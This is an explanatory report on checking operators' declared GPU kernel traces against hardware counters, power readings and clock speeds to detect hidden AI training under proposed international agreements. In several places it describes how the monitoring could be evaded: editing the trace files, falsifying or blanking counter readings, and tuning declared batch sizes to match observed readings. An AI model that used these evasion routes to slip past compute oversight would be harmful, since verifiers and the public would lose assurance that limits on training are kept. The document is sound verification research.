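# Cross-checking software traces against GPU hardware performance counters

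## Kernel traces, hardware counters and the claim being checked

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that carries out thousands of simple calculations in parallel, and large clusters of GPUs do the computing behind modern AI. The same GPUs can train a new model or answer users' questions with a finished one, which is called inference or serving, so an outsider who knows where the chips are knows little about their use. One way to learn more is to ask for kernel traces. A kernel here is a program launched on a GPU, such as one matrix multiplication, and is unrelated to an operating system's kernel. A kernel trace is a time-stamped software record of the kernels that ran, with their names, durations and often the dimensions of the matrices involved.

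Suppose the operator of a cluster, the party that owns or runs the hardware and controls its software, declares that the machines spent last month serving an existing language model to customers. The operator hands over kernel traces as its account of the work, called the declared trace. A verifier, perhaps a regulator or a treaty inspector, finds millions of entries that look like serving, but the declaration could still be false. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) assumes a verifier who gives no weight to the operator's word and has to rule out any undeclared work on the chip, especially hidden training. GPUs offer a second source of evidence in their hardware performance counters, circuits that count events or busy cycles while work runs. The verifier can check whether the declared work would have produced the counter readings.

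### Why it matters whether a cluster trained or served

Several proposed international agreements on AI would restrict training but let people keep using existing models. One example is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards AI far beyond human ability as an extinction risk. The draft would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and exempt smaller ones. Because existing models would stay in use, monitoring chips starts with distinguishing inference from training.

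The thresholds are small compared with what a large cluster can do. NVIDIA (2022) gives its H100, a data-centre GPU, a peak of about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI. At half that speed, 10²⁴ FLOP takes roughly 556,000 GPU-hours, which is 56 hours on a cluster of 10,000 H100s, or 0.6 percent of a year. An operator could therefore truthfully declare that it spent more than 99 percent of the year serving customers and still have broken the agreement's central rule in the remaining time, so checking that the declaration is roughly right isn't enough. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) write that a data centre would eventually have to argue that too few unverified chip-hours remain to carry out a violation. They call this a non-trivial argument for most methods of classifying work.

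*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, four include on-chip verification mechanisms, and three have someone rerun declared workloads. The paper distinguishes checks on chip activity, which catch prohibited work as it runs, from audits of declared training runs, which catch false declarations afterwards. Comparing a trace with counter readings combines elements of both, since it uses evidence of chip activity to audit a declaration. Interest in such checks extends beyond advocates of a halt. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how the two countries could turn AI governance goals into concrete claims that each can check.

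According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the line between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary for rules as inference-time computing makes models more capable and fine-tuning grows more powerful. Reinforcement learning already blurs the line. A model writes many answers, a program or another model grades them, and only then do the model's weights change, so much of the GPU time goes to generating text. A trace of those hours could be accurate kernel by kernel even if the claim that the cluster was serving customers was false, which raises serious doubt about using traces to check such claims.

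### What the chip does in training and in serving

A neural network is a stack of layers, most of which mainly multiply a matrix of incoming numbers by a matrix of weights, which are numbers adjusted during training. The input matrix X has b rows, one for each token (a word fragment that a language model reads), and d columns. The weight matrix W has d rows and e columns. The output Y = XW has b × e entries, and each takes about d multiplications and d additions, so the layer takes about 2bde FLOP. The forward pass runs the input through all the layers in order.

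Training adds two more stages. In the backward pass, the computer starts from the error in the final output and works back through the layers. At each layer it holds a matrix G, the same size as Y, which records how much the error would change if each entry of Y changed. It then computes XᵀG, which gives the change in error for each weight, and GWᵀ, which carries the error to the layer below. Each product takes another 2bde FLOP, so the backward pass takes about twice the FLOP of the forward pass. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) treats this ratio as a physical constraint on anyone who tries to disguise training as something else.

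The optimizer step comes last and adjusts every weight, using the results of the backward pass and, in common optimizers such as Adam, running averages from earlier steps. Adam does little arithmetic, with only a handful of operations per weight and no matrix multiplication, but it uses memory heavily because it reads and rewrites several numbers for each weight. Serving never changes the weights, so the optimizer step distinguishes training from serving. Kimpson counts a five-second stretch of activity as training only if it contains at least one complete step. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the electric current that GPUs draw and found that this update made training particularly recognizable.

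Serving runs only forward passes, in two phases that load the GPU very differently. During prefill, the GPU processes all the prompt's tokens together in large matrix multiplications. During decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, and each new token requires another pass through all the weights.

The parts of the chip help explain why the phases differ. NVIDIA lists 132 streaming multiprocessors (SMs), the processing blocks that make up the GPU, for the version of the H100 built for large servers. Each SM contains four tensor cores, units that only multiply matrices and add up the results, for 528 in all. The chip shares its package with 80 GB of fast memory, which can deliver about 3 TB per second. NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs, moves up to 900 GB per second in total, seven times as much as the standard PCIe link to the rest of the server. Training across many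 GPUs sends traffic over such connections because the chips have to combine the results of their backward passes. Serving may do so too when a model is too big for one chip.

A model with 35 billion weights of two bytes each fills 70 GB, which the H100's memory takes about 23 milliseconds to read once. Prefill of a 2,000-token prompt needs about two operations per weight per token, or 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. The tensor cores need at least 140 milliseconds for that, so arithmetic limits the speed. Decoding one token for one user requires the same 23 milliseconds of reading but less than a tenth of a millisecond of arithmetic, so the tensor cores would be idle more than 99 percent of the time. Real servers narrow the gap by decoding for many users at once, so that each reading of the weights yields many tokens. Even so, prefill loads the chip much as the forward pass of training does, and decode usually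 doesn't, so an operator who declares mostly decode is also making a claim about the physical load on the chip.

### A trace is a file, and a counter is a circuit

Most AI developers write their programs in a framework, a software library that supplies the layers and the training machinery. The best-known is PyTorch. The documentation of PyTorch's *torch.profiler* (2020) explains that developers create a framework-level trace by wrapping part of their program in the profiler. The profiler records each operation that the framework starts and uses NVIDIA's CUPTI library to track the kernels on the GPU. The trace omits code outside the wrapper. Developers can also record only a few steps of a long run, which is sensible because recording slows the program down.

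Several details useful to a verifier are optional. The profiler stores matrix dimensions only on request. It can also estimate FLOP for matrix multiplication and two-dimensional convolution, but it does so by formula from the recorded operations, so the figures are not an independent measurement. Developers can add their own labels and notes. The profiler writes the result to disk as JSON, a plain text format.

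Torch-Spyre's *Trace Analysis*, the manual for a PyTorch extension that supports another make of AI chip, shows a trace as a list of timed entries, each with a name such as "aten::mm" (PyTorch's name for a matrix multiplication), a category, a start time and a duration. Wafer's *Creating Traces*, a software vendor's guide, includes a template for writing such entries by hand, including the "kernel" category, for developers who have timing data from other tools. Engineers built profilers to find slow code, a task that gives them no motive to falsify traces. A declared trace, taken alone, is therefore an ordinary text file. Anyone with a text editor can change a name or delete a row, and nothing in the format ties an entry to an event on a chip.

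A hardware counter for the tensor cores counts the clock cycles they spend multiplying matrices, whatever name the program gives the kernel. Renaming the kernel in the trace afterwards doesn't change that count. If a trace shows ten seconds of decode for a single user, but the counter shows the tensor cores were busy for most of that time, the two records conflict and the verifier has reason to ask for an explanation.

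Because counters record activity regardless of its label, a reading contains no kernel names, no matrix dimensions and no indication of which model ran. This appeals to the inspected party, since a reading reveals far less than a full account of the work would. It also means that counters can contradict a trace but cannot replace one. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sorts the properties a verifier might check into three sets: compute accounting (how much work the chips did), workload classification (what kind of work it was) and detailed verification of properties such as the contents of the training data. Counters most directly measure the amount of work. A kernel-by-kernel trace gives more detail than a statement of the amount or kind of work, which helps the verifier because each named kernel, with its duration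 and matrix size, is another point where a false trace can conflict with the counter readings.

### Two kinds of inspected party

Rahman and Tajdari distinguish two people who might want to hide training. One is a cloud tenant, who rents GPU time and controls only their own programs. The cloud provider, who is the verifier in this case, controls the host's operating system, the software that divides machines among customers, and the hardware. The tenant might present training as inference, or split a large training run among several providers so that no single one sees enough to report. Until its repeal in January 2025, a US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. Rahman and Tajdari point out that catching a split run depends on each provider being able to classify the work on its own GPUs.

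The other party is the operator, who owns or runs the hardware and faces an outside regulator. The operator controls all the software on the machines and decides what runs when. For this case Rahman and Tajdari have to assume that the chips prevent the operator from switching off or altering the readings, or from feeding invented ones to the monitor, a protection that current software cannot provide. O'Gara and colleagues express a related doubt about NVIDIA's management software, including DCGM, the monitoring program that reports counter readings. They considered using it to limit how many chips a cluster can connect, and thought it perhaps the easiest solution with a friendly owner, but found it unclear whether anyone could rely on it for enforcement without opening cheap ways to tamper. Saleh K. (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, starts from the same worry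 that today's GPUs expose little trusted telemetry (readings about a chip's state and activity) and that resourceful adversaries can modify or virtualize the chips.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide verification into subgoals: confirming that declared uses of computing are accurate and comply with the rules, that known data centres have no large undeclared uses, and that no one has a large hidden cluster. Comparing a trace with counters can help with the accuracy of declarations and with undeclared use inside known data centres, but it cannot detect a cluster the verifier does not know about. Baker and colleagues stress that a violator will target whichever subgoal offers the best chance of escaping detection.

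They also propose six largely independent layers of evidence: security features on the chip, taps on the network between chips, analog sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Counters share the main weakness of the on-chip layer, because the chip that does the work also produces the evidence about it. Baker and colleagues think the security features of current and next-generation AI chips are unlikely to be robust.

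Checking a trace against counter readings raises two questions. The first is how many different traces are consistent with a true reading, and whether any of them describe forbidden work. Experimenters can largely answer this on machines they control, because it depends on arithmetic and on how chips behave. The second is whether the verifier received the number that the circuit counted. This is a security question, because a reading passes through firmware and software before anyone logs it. When a tenant is being checked, the first question is the main difficulty, because the provider collects the readings beneath the level that the tenant controls. An operator could defeat the check by falsifying the readings or by running hidden training whose true readings could also have come from serving.

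## What each GPU counter measures

A counter reading usually reaches the verifier as a fraction between 0 and 1, so its meaning depends on what the chip counted and what the software divided the count by. On NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs, the readings usually come from Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM). The *Profiling* section of the DCGM manual describes the values as averages over an interval, "not a kernel trace". DCGM provides them on data-centre chips from the Volta generation (2017) onwards, and only administrators can collect them.

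### How busy the processing blocks were

Graphics-engine activity is the fraction of time in which any part of the chip's graphics or compute engines was active, so it covers AI work despite its name. A single small kernel that keeps one SM busy for a whole second gives a reading of 1.0, even if the H100's other 131 SMs are idle. The counter therefore doesn't measure how heavily the chip is loaded, though engineers often read it that way.

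SM activity is the fraction of time in which an SM had at least one active warp, averaged over all the SMs. A warp is a group of 32 threads that execute together. On a GPU with 132 SMs, a small kernel that runs continuously on one SM would give an SM activity of 1/132, or less than 0.01. NVIDIA counts a warp as active even while it waits for data from memory, so SM activity doesn't measure time spent computing, though it is often read that way. An SM that only waits for memory counts the same as one that multiplies matrices the whole time. Decode for a few users can therefore show high SM activity while the tensor cores are almost idle.

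Occupancy is the number of warps resident on an SM as a fraction of the most it can hold. The A100, the H100's predecessor, can hold 2,048 threads per SM, or 64 warps. A single warp that stays resident for the whole interval gives an SM activity of 1.0 and an occupancy of about 0.016. According to NVIDIA, higher occupancy means more work done for kernels limited by memory speed, but not necessarily for kernels limited by arithmetic. Occupancy also depends on the kernel's code, including how many registers each thread uses, so two kernels that do the same arithmetic can have different occupancies.

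Tensor activity is the fraction of cycles in which the tensor cores' pipeline was active. A reading of 1.0 means that the SMs issued a tensor instruction every other cycle for the whole interval. The reading measures busy cycles rather than FLOP, and it combines matrix arithmetic in 16-bit floating point with integer arithmetic. NVIDIA's *Field Identifiers*, the catalogue of everything DCGM can report, also lists separate readings for each format, which a verifier would need to convert cycles into operations.

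Tensor activity averages over both SMs and time, so quite different situations can produce the same value. The other two readings often distinguish between them. The table assumes a one-second interval and a constant clock speed.

| What happened during the second | Graphics-engine activity | SM activity | Tensor activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the SMs multiplied matrices at full rate throughout | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
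| All SMs ran throughout, with their tensor cores busy a fifth of the time | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| All SMs multiplied matrices at full rate for 0.2 seconds, then the chip idled | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

A verifier who receives only tensor activity can't tell a short burst of intense matrix work from a second of light, steady work. With the other two readings, the verifier can tell these three examples apart, though mixtures of them remain ambiguous.

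The SMs in Blackwell, the generation after the H100's, contain a new control unit that NVIDIA calls the Tensor Core unit, which has its own activity reading in NVIDIA's profilers. According to a reply on NVIDIA's developer forum, this unit hands out instructions, while the matrix units that do the multiplying sit elsewhere in the SM. The control unit has other jobs too, so its reading can exceed the one for the matrix units, although the two tend to be close in practice. A verifier with a reading labelled "tensor core" needs to know which of the two it is.

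### Ordinary arithmetic

The FP16, FP32 and FP64 readings give the fraction of cycles in which the pipelines for 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit floating-point numbers were active. These pipelines handle ordinary arithmetic outside the tensor cores. FP16 activity is a poor measure of AI work, even though AI developers do most of their matrix multiplication in 16-bit formats, because NVIDIA excludes the tensor cores' 16-bit matrix instructions from it. A chip could train a model continuously in 16-bit arithmetic and show FP16 activity near zero.

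NVIDIA defines FP32 activity as activity of a pipeline that handles both 32-bit floating-point and integer arithmetic, so a program that mostly does integer calculations can raise it. FP64 and FP32 activity are not directly comparable. On Volta chips, an FP64 activity of 1.0 means one instruction per SM every fourth cycle, while an FP32 activity of 1.0 means one every other cycle. If both are 0.5, the chip issued twice as many FP32 instructions as FP64 instructions.

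These readings still matter for AI workloads, because Adam's update would register here and in memory traffic while leaving tensor activity low.

### Memory and links

DRAM activity is the fraction of cycles in which the GPU sent data to its own memory or received data from it. NVIDIA puts the highest achievable value at about 0.8, so a reading of 0.8 doesn't mean that a fifth of the capacity is spare. At that limit, an H100 takes about 29 milliseconds to read a 70 GB model once, compared with 23 milliseconds at 1.0. A verifier who expected 1.0 from memory-limited decode would wrongly conclude that the chip had been underused.

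A chip can also be busy while DRAM activity is low. NVIDIA supplies a test program that generates a known load for checking the counters. In its example on an A100, the tensor cores performed about 253 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Tensor activity read 0.93 and graphics-engine activity 0.97, but DRAM activity read 0.000. The test evidently kept its matrices in the small, fast memory on the chip. Real AI models are far too big to fit there, but the example shows why a verifier can't infer the amount of matrix arithmetic from memory traffic alone.

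For NVLink and PCIe, DCGM reports the data that the GPU transmitted and received, as average rates in bytes per second. One gigabyte moved in a short burst gives the same one-second reading as one gigabyte moved steadily over that second, so the reading isn't evidence of continuous communication. NVIDIA's *Profiling* states that the NVLink figure excludes protocol headers, the addressing information sent with each packet of data, while its *Field Identifiers* states that the figure includes them. A verifier could find out which is correct for a given chip by sending a known amount of data between two GPUs and comparing it with the reading.

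According to both documents, PCIe figures include headers, so they slightly overstate the data moved. The more common error is to misread the direction of PCIe traffic. NVIDIA labels traffic relative to the GPU, so a copy from the server's main memory to the GPU counts as data received.

### What an average hides

DCGM reports one value per second by default, and users can shorten the interval to as little as 100 milliseconds. At 23 milliseconds per decode pass through the 70 GB model, a one-second reading averages up to 43 passes, and a 100-millisecond reading averages about four. Ten milliseconds of full-rate matrix work raises a one-second tensor reading by only 0.01.

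Some chips can't record all their counters at once. The V100, a Volta chip, can't record SM activity or occupancy at the same time as tensor activity. The later T4 can, but it still needs a separate pass for each of FP16 and FP64 activity. DCGM works around this by multiplexing, which means it switches between groups of counters and estimates each reading from the part of the interval in which it sampled that counter's group. It can miss a short event that occurs while it is sampling a different group. NVIDIA warns that at high collection rates, multiplexing also produces zeros. A verifier could mistake these zeros for an idle chip.

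DCGM also returns blank values when engineers pause its collection. NVIDIA advises them to do this while using its developer profilers, which compete with DCGM for the same counters. The blanks affect every GPU that the monitoring process covers, even if the engineer is profiling only one. They can therefore have an innocent explanation, but they still leave the verifier with no evidence for that period. An agreement that relied on DCGM would need to limit how many blank hours an operator may have.

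NVIDIA lets owners split some GPUs into as many as seven instances for different users, and DCGM can report activity for the whole GPU or for each instance. In NVIDIA's example, two instances with 42 SMs each are about 98.6 percent active, while the whole GPU is 84.5 percent active because only 84 of the 98 SMs available to instances are in use. Both readings are correct, so a verifier has to know which one the log contains.

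Profilers such as Nsight Systems, NVIDIA's tool for recording a program's activity along a timeline, produce kernel-by-kernel records. According to NVIDIA's *User Guide*, the tool normally traces only the program it launched and any processes that program starts. An optional system-wide mode covers more but misses programs that a different user runs. A whole-GPU counter reading includes every program on the GPU, so an undeclared program's work raises the reading without appearing in the trace, even if nobody edited the trace.

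On GPUs from Blackwell onwards, Nsight Systems records kernels by default through an event system built into the chip, which usually slows programs less than the older software method. NVIDIA recommends the software method in virtual machines, on partitioned GPUs and in confidential-computing mode, which protects a customer's data from the machine's owner. Many cloud tenants would fall into one of these categories, so they would still depend on software traces.

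### The newer route through NVML

NVIDIA also offers counter readings through the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML), its basic interface for information such as power, temperature and clock speeds. Its standard command-line monitor, nvidia-smi, uses the same library. The counter part of NVML is called GPU Performance Monitoring (GPM). As NVIDIA's *GPM Functions* describes, a program samples the counters twice, then asks NVML to calculate the readings for the time between the samples.

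GPM works only on Hopper chips (the H100's generation) and later. The two samples should be more than 100 milliseconds apart because the chip refreshes its internal samples only about every 100 milliseconds, so GPM's time resolution is no finer than DCGM's. Its readings largely match DCGM's.

Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring*, tested GPM on a cluster with 208 H100s at RWTH Aachen University. They note that GPM needs no software beyond NVML, and they saw no interference with DCGM or NVIDIA's profilers. Because the chip accumulates its counts continuously, the readings include short spikes of activity between samples.

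They also found that SM activity sometimes exceeded graphics-engine activity, even though an SM can't be active while the whole engine is idle. This happens because graphics-engine activity is a share of time, while SM activity is a share of clock cycles. A GPU often lowers its clock speed when idle, so an idle second contains fewer cycles than a busy one, and a share of cycles gives busy periods too much weight. In the table above, the burst followed by idling could therefore give an SM activity greater than 0.2. Wassermann and colleagues saw signs of the same effect in tensor activity.

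Their worked example shows how to correct for it. Suppose that the graphics engine was active for 60 percent of an interval and SM activity read 0.30. Dividing 0.30 by 0.60 suggests that SMs were active half the time while kernels ran. But the clock averaged about 1,635 MHz over the interval and 1,850 MHz while kernels ran, so the right answer is

0.30 × 1,635 / (1,850 × 0.60) ≈ 0.44.

The researchers checked the method by comparing GPM with Nsight Compute, NVIDIA's profiler for individual kernels. The raw GPM values differed from the profiler's by an average of 28 percentage points for SM activity and 9 for occupancy. Correction reduced these differences to 2.3 points and 1 point. Much of the raw gap may not be error, because raw GPM values include idle time between kernels and the corrected values don't. The test programs were a quantum-chemistry package, a linear-algebra benchmark and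 a suite of scientific codes, so the results only indirectly support using the method on AI workloads. Locking the clock would avoid the problem, but the researchers considered it undesirable because it wastes energy or slows programs down.

Counter readings can also be mistimed. In one test, GPM readings collected through nvidia-smi arrived one interval late. With a 90-second interval, traffic from a job that ended at 17:18:58 appeared in the 17:21:07 entry instead of the 17:19:36 entry. Comparing that log with a kernel trace would show kernels running while the GPU appeared idle, so an operator who reported accurately would seem dishonest.

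In January 2026 Wassermann and colleagues noted that GPM gave users calculated readings but not the underlying counts. NVIDIA's current list of GPM readings, *GPM Enums*, includes counts since the last reboot for SM cycles, tensor cycles, ordinary arithmetic, PCIe traffic and each NVLink connection. DCGM's catalogue has similar running totals. These suit a verifier, who can subtract the count at the start of a month from the count at the end to get the month's total, even if the monitoring software failed in between. The total doesn't show when the work happened, and a reboot resets the counts. Neither tool lists a running total for the GPU's own memory.

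### Separating memory reads from writes

Only training rewrites the weights, so the ratio of memory reads to writes could help a verifier distinguish training from serving. DCGM's DRAM activity metric doesn't give this ratio because it combines reads and writes in one number. GPM also combines them, reporting the memory bandwidth in use as a single percentage of the theoretical maximum.

Nsight Compute measures reads and writes separately. *Measuring peak read/write bandwidth across device memory*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, lists its metrics for bytes read and bytes written, which a developer can request as totals or as percentages of the peak. Nsight Compute examines kernels one at a time and reruns a kernel when it can't collect all the requested metrics in a single pass, which can slow a program severely. A verifier could use it on a short sample, or when rerunning part of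 the declared work, but not to watch a live cluster all year.

Nsight Systems is a possible compromise, since it can sample counters while a program runs normally. According to another forum thread, *How to get memory access profile (over time) inside a kernel?*, it samples at high frequency but gives totals for the whole GPU. The evidence that those samples separate reads from writes is weaker. It comes from yudong.wu's question, *How to collect GPU memory bandwidth usage data with nsys profiler on Pegasus?*, which mentions read and write bandwidth among the sampled metrics, but the user's machine, a computer for cars, turned out not to support the sampling. Nsight Systems can list the metrics available on a given chip, so a verifier should check there before building a test on the ratio.

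Running Nsight Systems continuously would be hard at its normal sampling rate. NVIDIA leaves the sampling off by default and sets its rate at 10,000 samples per second, within a range from 10 to 200,000. At the default rate, 10,000 GPUs would produce about 35 TB of data a day for each metric, if every value took four bytes. At 10 samples per second they would produce 35 GB, which is easy to store, but DCGM would still have to stop using its counters. On Hopper and later chips, GPM might provide the continuous record while Nsight Systems samples reads and writes, since the Aachen researchers saw no conflict between them. However, they were only one team and weren't trying to run both for months.

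### Power comes from a sensor

Unlike a counter reading, a power reading comes from a sensor, which can be miscalibrated or miss a change between samples. NVIDIA lists three relevant readings: power usage, instantaneous power, and the total energy consumed since the driver was last reloaded. Dividing the change in total energy by the elapsed time gives average power.

Wassermann and colleagues used that calculation to compare power with activity over four weeks of ordinary use. Power had a correlation of 0.95 with SM activity, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Its correlation was 0.86 with graphics-engine activity, 0.84 with occupancy, and 0.79 with the older utilization figure in nvidia-smi. Power can therefore serve as a rough check on SM activity, but it can't replace tensor activity, since many kinds of computation draw a lot of power.

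Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, compared the on-board power readings from nvidia-smi with external meters on many NVIDIA GPUs. They found errors of about 5 percent, or 35 watts on an H100 drawing its full 700 watts, whereas NVIDIA claimed an accuracy of 5 watts. They also found that the A100 and H100 sampled power during only a quarter of the running time, so a program whose power rises and falls in step with the sampling can get a badly wrong average. For a verifier, only large or persistent mismatches between on-board power and the declared work deserve an explanation.

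### AMD's readings

AMD's data-centre GPUs have their own monitoring software. AMD's *List of Available Metrics* includes activity percentages for the graphics engine and the memory engine, socket power, and accumulated energy. It also includes separate totals for data read and written over XGMI, AMD's counterpart to NVLink. Those totals cover the links between chips, so they don't separate reads from writes in the GPU's own memory. AMD can also report what share of the GPU's compute units, which roughly correspond to SMs, each process occupies. The DCGM activity readings above include no direct equivalent.

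The counters a verifier can read depend on how the owner has set up the machine. When a cloud provider divides an AMD GPU among virtual machines, the host software still reports engine activity, memory activity and socket power, but not each process's occupancy, the memory in use, accumulated energy or the XGMI read and write totals. A provider checking a tenant's declaration would therefore have less data than an operator with direct access to the same chip. If the owner splits the GPU into partitions, only the main partition has a real power reading. The others report zero because they have no sensor, and a verifier who didn't know that could mistake them for idle.

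## Predicting counter readings from a declared trace

A verifier who knows what each counter measures can calculate the readings that the declared work should have produced. The kernels in a trace imply certain amounts of matrix arithmetic, memory traffic and communication, which the verifier can convert into expected readings using the chip's specifications. The calculation needs matrix dimensions. Recording them is optional in PyTorch's profiler, so an agreement that relied on this check would have to require operators to do so.

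### The calculation

The verifier works through the trace in five steps.

1. Read each kernel's GPU, start time, end time, matrix dimensions and number format.
2. Calculate the kernel's FLOP and the bytes it moves. Multiplying an M × K matrix by a K × N matrix takes 2MNK FLOP. In the simplest estimate, the kernel reads both inputs from the GPU's memory once and writes the result once, which comes to 2(MK + KN + MN) bytes in a 16-bit format.
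3. Add up the FLOP and the bytes that fall in each sampling interval. If a kernel runs across the boundary between two intervals, split its work in proportion to the time it spent in each.
4. Convert the totals into expected readings.
5. Subtract the expected readings from the recorded ones and flag any interval where the difference exceeds a set tolerance.

Splitting a kernel assumes that it does its work at a steady rate. Panigrahy, Kota and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring GPU Memory Traffic on the NVIDIA GB10 Without C2C Telemetry*, make the same assumption about counter samples that span two phases of a program, and report how much of each total came from split samples. A verifier could likewise report how much of each prediction came from split kernels, since a prediction made mostly of them deserves less weight.

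Two formulas do the conversion in step 4:

tensor activity ≈ FLOP in the interval / (interval length × peak FLOP rate at the actual clock speed)

DRAM activity ≈ bytes moved / (interval length × peak memory bandwidth)

The peak FLOP rate is the number of SMs, times the FLOP each SM can do per clock cycle, times the clock speed. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, give the figures for 16-bit arithmetic on an H100:

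132 × 4,096 × 1.83 GHz ≈ 989 trillion FLOP per second (TFLOP/s).

They work at NVIDIA and use the first formula in reverse, multiplying tensor activity by the ratio of actual to maximum clock speed to get the share of the peak rate that a job achieved. They wanted to find inefficient jobs across a large fleet without asking anyone to change their code.

NVLink traffic needs less conversion because DCGM already reports bytes per second. The verifier adds up the data that the declared communication would send and divides by the interval length. Suppose eight GPUs train copies of a model with 3 billion weights and combine their gradients after every step. In a ring all-reduce, a common method, each GPU sends 2 × 7/8 of the data, or 10.5 GB if the gradients take up 6 GB. With one step every 0.6 seconds, each GPU would send 17.5 GB per second on average. If the trace instead declares that each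 GPU serves its own copy of the model, the predicted NVLink traffic is almost zero.

### Why the clock speed matters

A verifier who relies on a GPU's advertised peak can misjudge how much arithmetic it did. NVIDIA's sample load test on an A100 recorded about 253 TFLOP/s at a tensor activity of 0.93. NVIDIA (2020) gives the A100's peak as 312 TFLOP/s, so an activity of 0.93 should mean 290 TFLOP/s. The test therefore appears to have done 13 percent less arithmetic than the counter implies.

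A lower clock speed would explain the gap. The advertised peak assumes 1.41 GHz, the A100's boost clock, which is the highest speed NVIDIA rates it for. The A100 has 108 SMs that each do 2,048 FLOP per cycle, or 221,184 for the chip. The clock speed that fits the test is therefore

253 × 10¹² / (0.93 × 221,184) ≈ 1.23 GHz.

The clock explanation is an inference, because the sample output doesn't include the clock speed. The gap might also come from tensor instructions that did less useful arithmetic than they could have. NVIDIA's second sample, with the A100 split into two instances of 42 SMs each, gives 108 TFLOP/s per instance at an activity of 0.95, which implies a clock of about 1.32 GHz. The chip had fewer SMs to power in that test and could have run them faster, so the two samples are consistent with the clock explanation but don't prove it.

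Measurements show that the effect is large on newer chips. Pedersen and colleagues recorded an H100's clock 1,000 times per second while it continuously multiplied large matrices. The clock ranged from about 1.20 to 1.56 GHz, with a mean of 1.35, because the chip adjusted its speed to its power draw and temperature. At the mean clock, the peak is about 731 TFLOP/s. A verifier who used 989 TFLOP/s instead would predict a tensor activity of 0.74 for a chip whose tensor cores were busy the whole time, and would conclude that a quarter of the work was missing from an accurate trace.

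In *Discrepancy in Tensor Core FP16 Performance Ceiling on H100 SXM*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user asked why Nsight Compute showed a ceiling of around 700 TFLOP/s for an H100. A reply explained that the tool calculates the ceiling from the measured clock, which was 1.39 GHz, and that by default it holds the chip at its base clock to keep repeated measurements consistent.

The H100's SMs can reach 1.98 GHz, but its tensor cores reach only 1.83 GHz in 16-bit and 8-bit formats. Using the higher figure overstates peak throughput in those formats by 8 percent.

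The recorded clock speed adds its own error because DCGM samples it at one instant, unlike tensor activity. On the H100 above, a single sample could have been 15 percent above the mean or 11 percent below it. These errors mostly cancel over longer periods. Pedersen and colleagues ran matrix multiplications for 50 minutes on a GB200, a later NVIDIA system, and found that sampling every 30 seconds instead of every second changed their estimate by no more than about 0.2 percentage points. A verifier who can read the chip's running count of busy tensor cycles doesn't need the clock speed, because each busy cycle corresponds to a fixed amount of arithmetic.

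### A decode trace and a training reading

Suppose an operator declares an hour of decode on an H100, running a 3-billion-parameter model in a 16-bit format. The trace shows batches of 32, so the GPU generates the next token for each of 32 answers in every pass through the weights. For one second of that hour, the tensor activity reading is 0.5.

Each decode step reads all the weights, which fill 6 GB. NVIDIA lists the H100's memory bandwidth as 3.35 TB per second, and DRAM activity peaks at about 0.8 in practice, so reading the weights takes at least 2.2 milliseconds. At two operations per weight per token, the arithmetic is

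2 × 3 billion × 32 = 192 billion FLOP,

which takes 0.19 milliseconds at the peak rate. Tensor activity therefore can't exceed about 0.19 / 2.2 ≈ 0.09.

A training step on the same model does far more arithmetic for each byte. Forward and backward passes together take about six operations per weight per token, so a step on 16,384 tokens needs

6 × 3 billion × 16,384 ≈ 295 trillion FLOP.

The training step takes 0.6 seconds at half of the peak rate, so tensor activity during the step would be 0.5. The reading in the operator's log matches what training would produce and is more than five times what the declared decode could produce. The trace therefore fails the check for that second. The excess tensor activity is 0.41, or about 400 trillion FLOP at full clock speed, which is more than a whole training step requires.

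The number of weights cancels out of the decode calculation because memory reads and arithmetic both grow in proportion to it. For any 16-bit model that fits this simple description, the highest possible reading on an H100 is about 0.0027 times the batch size. A reading of 0.5 would need a batch of at least about 185, and many real services use batches that large. *Write-up of Reiner Pope's Lecture* (Solmaz, 2026) reports an estimate by Pope, who runs a company that designs AI chips, that memory and arithmetic take equal time at a batch of about 300, or several times more for models that use only some of their weights for each token. It adds that providers often run batches two or three times the balanced size. The reading of 0.5 contradicts this particular trace, but not the claim that the GPU was serving customers. An operator who saw the reading before writing the trace could choose a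 batch size to match.

The example also leaves out attention, the part of a language model that relates each new token to the earlier ones, and the cached context, a stored record of those earlier tokens. Attention usually needs little arithmetic, but the GPU rereads the cached context at every step, and that can be a lot of data. Panigrahy and colleagues found that Mistral 7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, stored 128 KB for each token of context. If the example's model stored as much, 32 conversations of 1,500 tokens each would add about 6.3 GB of memory reads to every step. This would roughly double memory traffic and lower the ceiling on tensor activity to about 0.04. Leaving out cached context therefore makes the check too lenient towards the operator.

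The memory part of the calculation holds up well in tests. Panigrahy and colleagues measured an unmodified server running Mistral 7B on the GB10, a small desktop system whose GPU shares memory with the main processor. They predicted from the model's size that each token would require reading 13.45 GB with a context of 1,510 tokens, and measured 13.47 GB. Decode used 83 percent of the memory bandwidth that NVIDIA specifies, close to the 80 percent limit on its data-centre GPUs. They tested one request at a time, so the result provides little evidence about large batches. *SLIM* (2026) found that decode with the same model in batches of eight saturated the memory while the tensor cores and SMs did little work.

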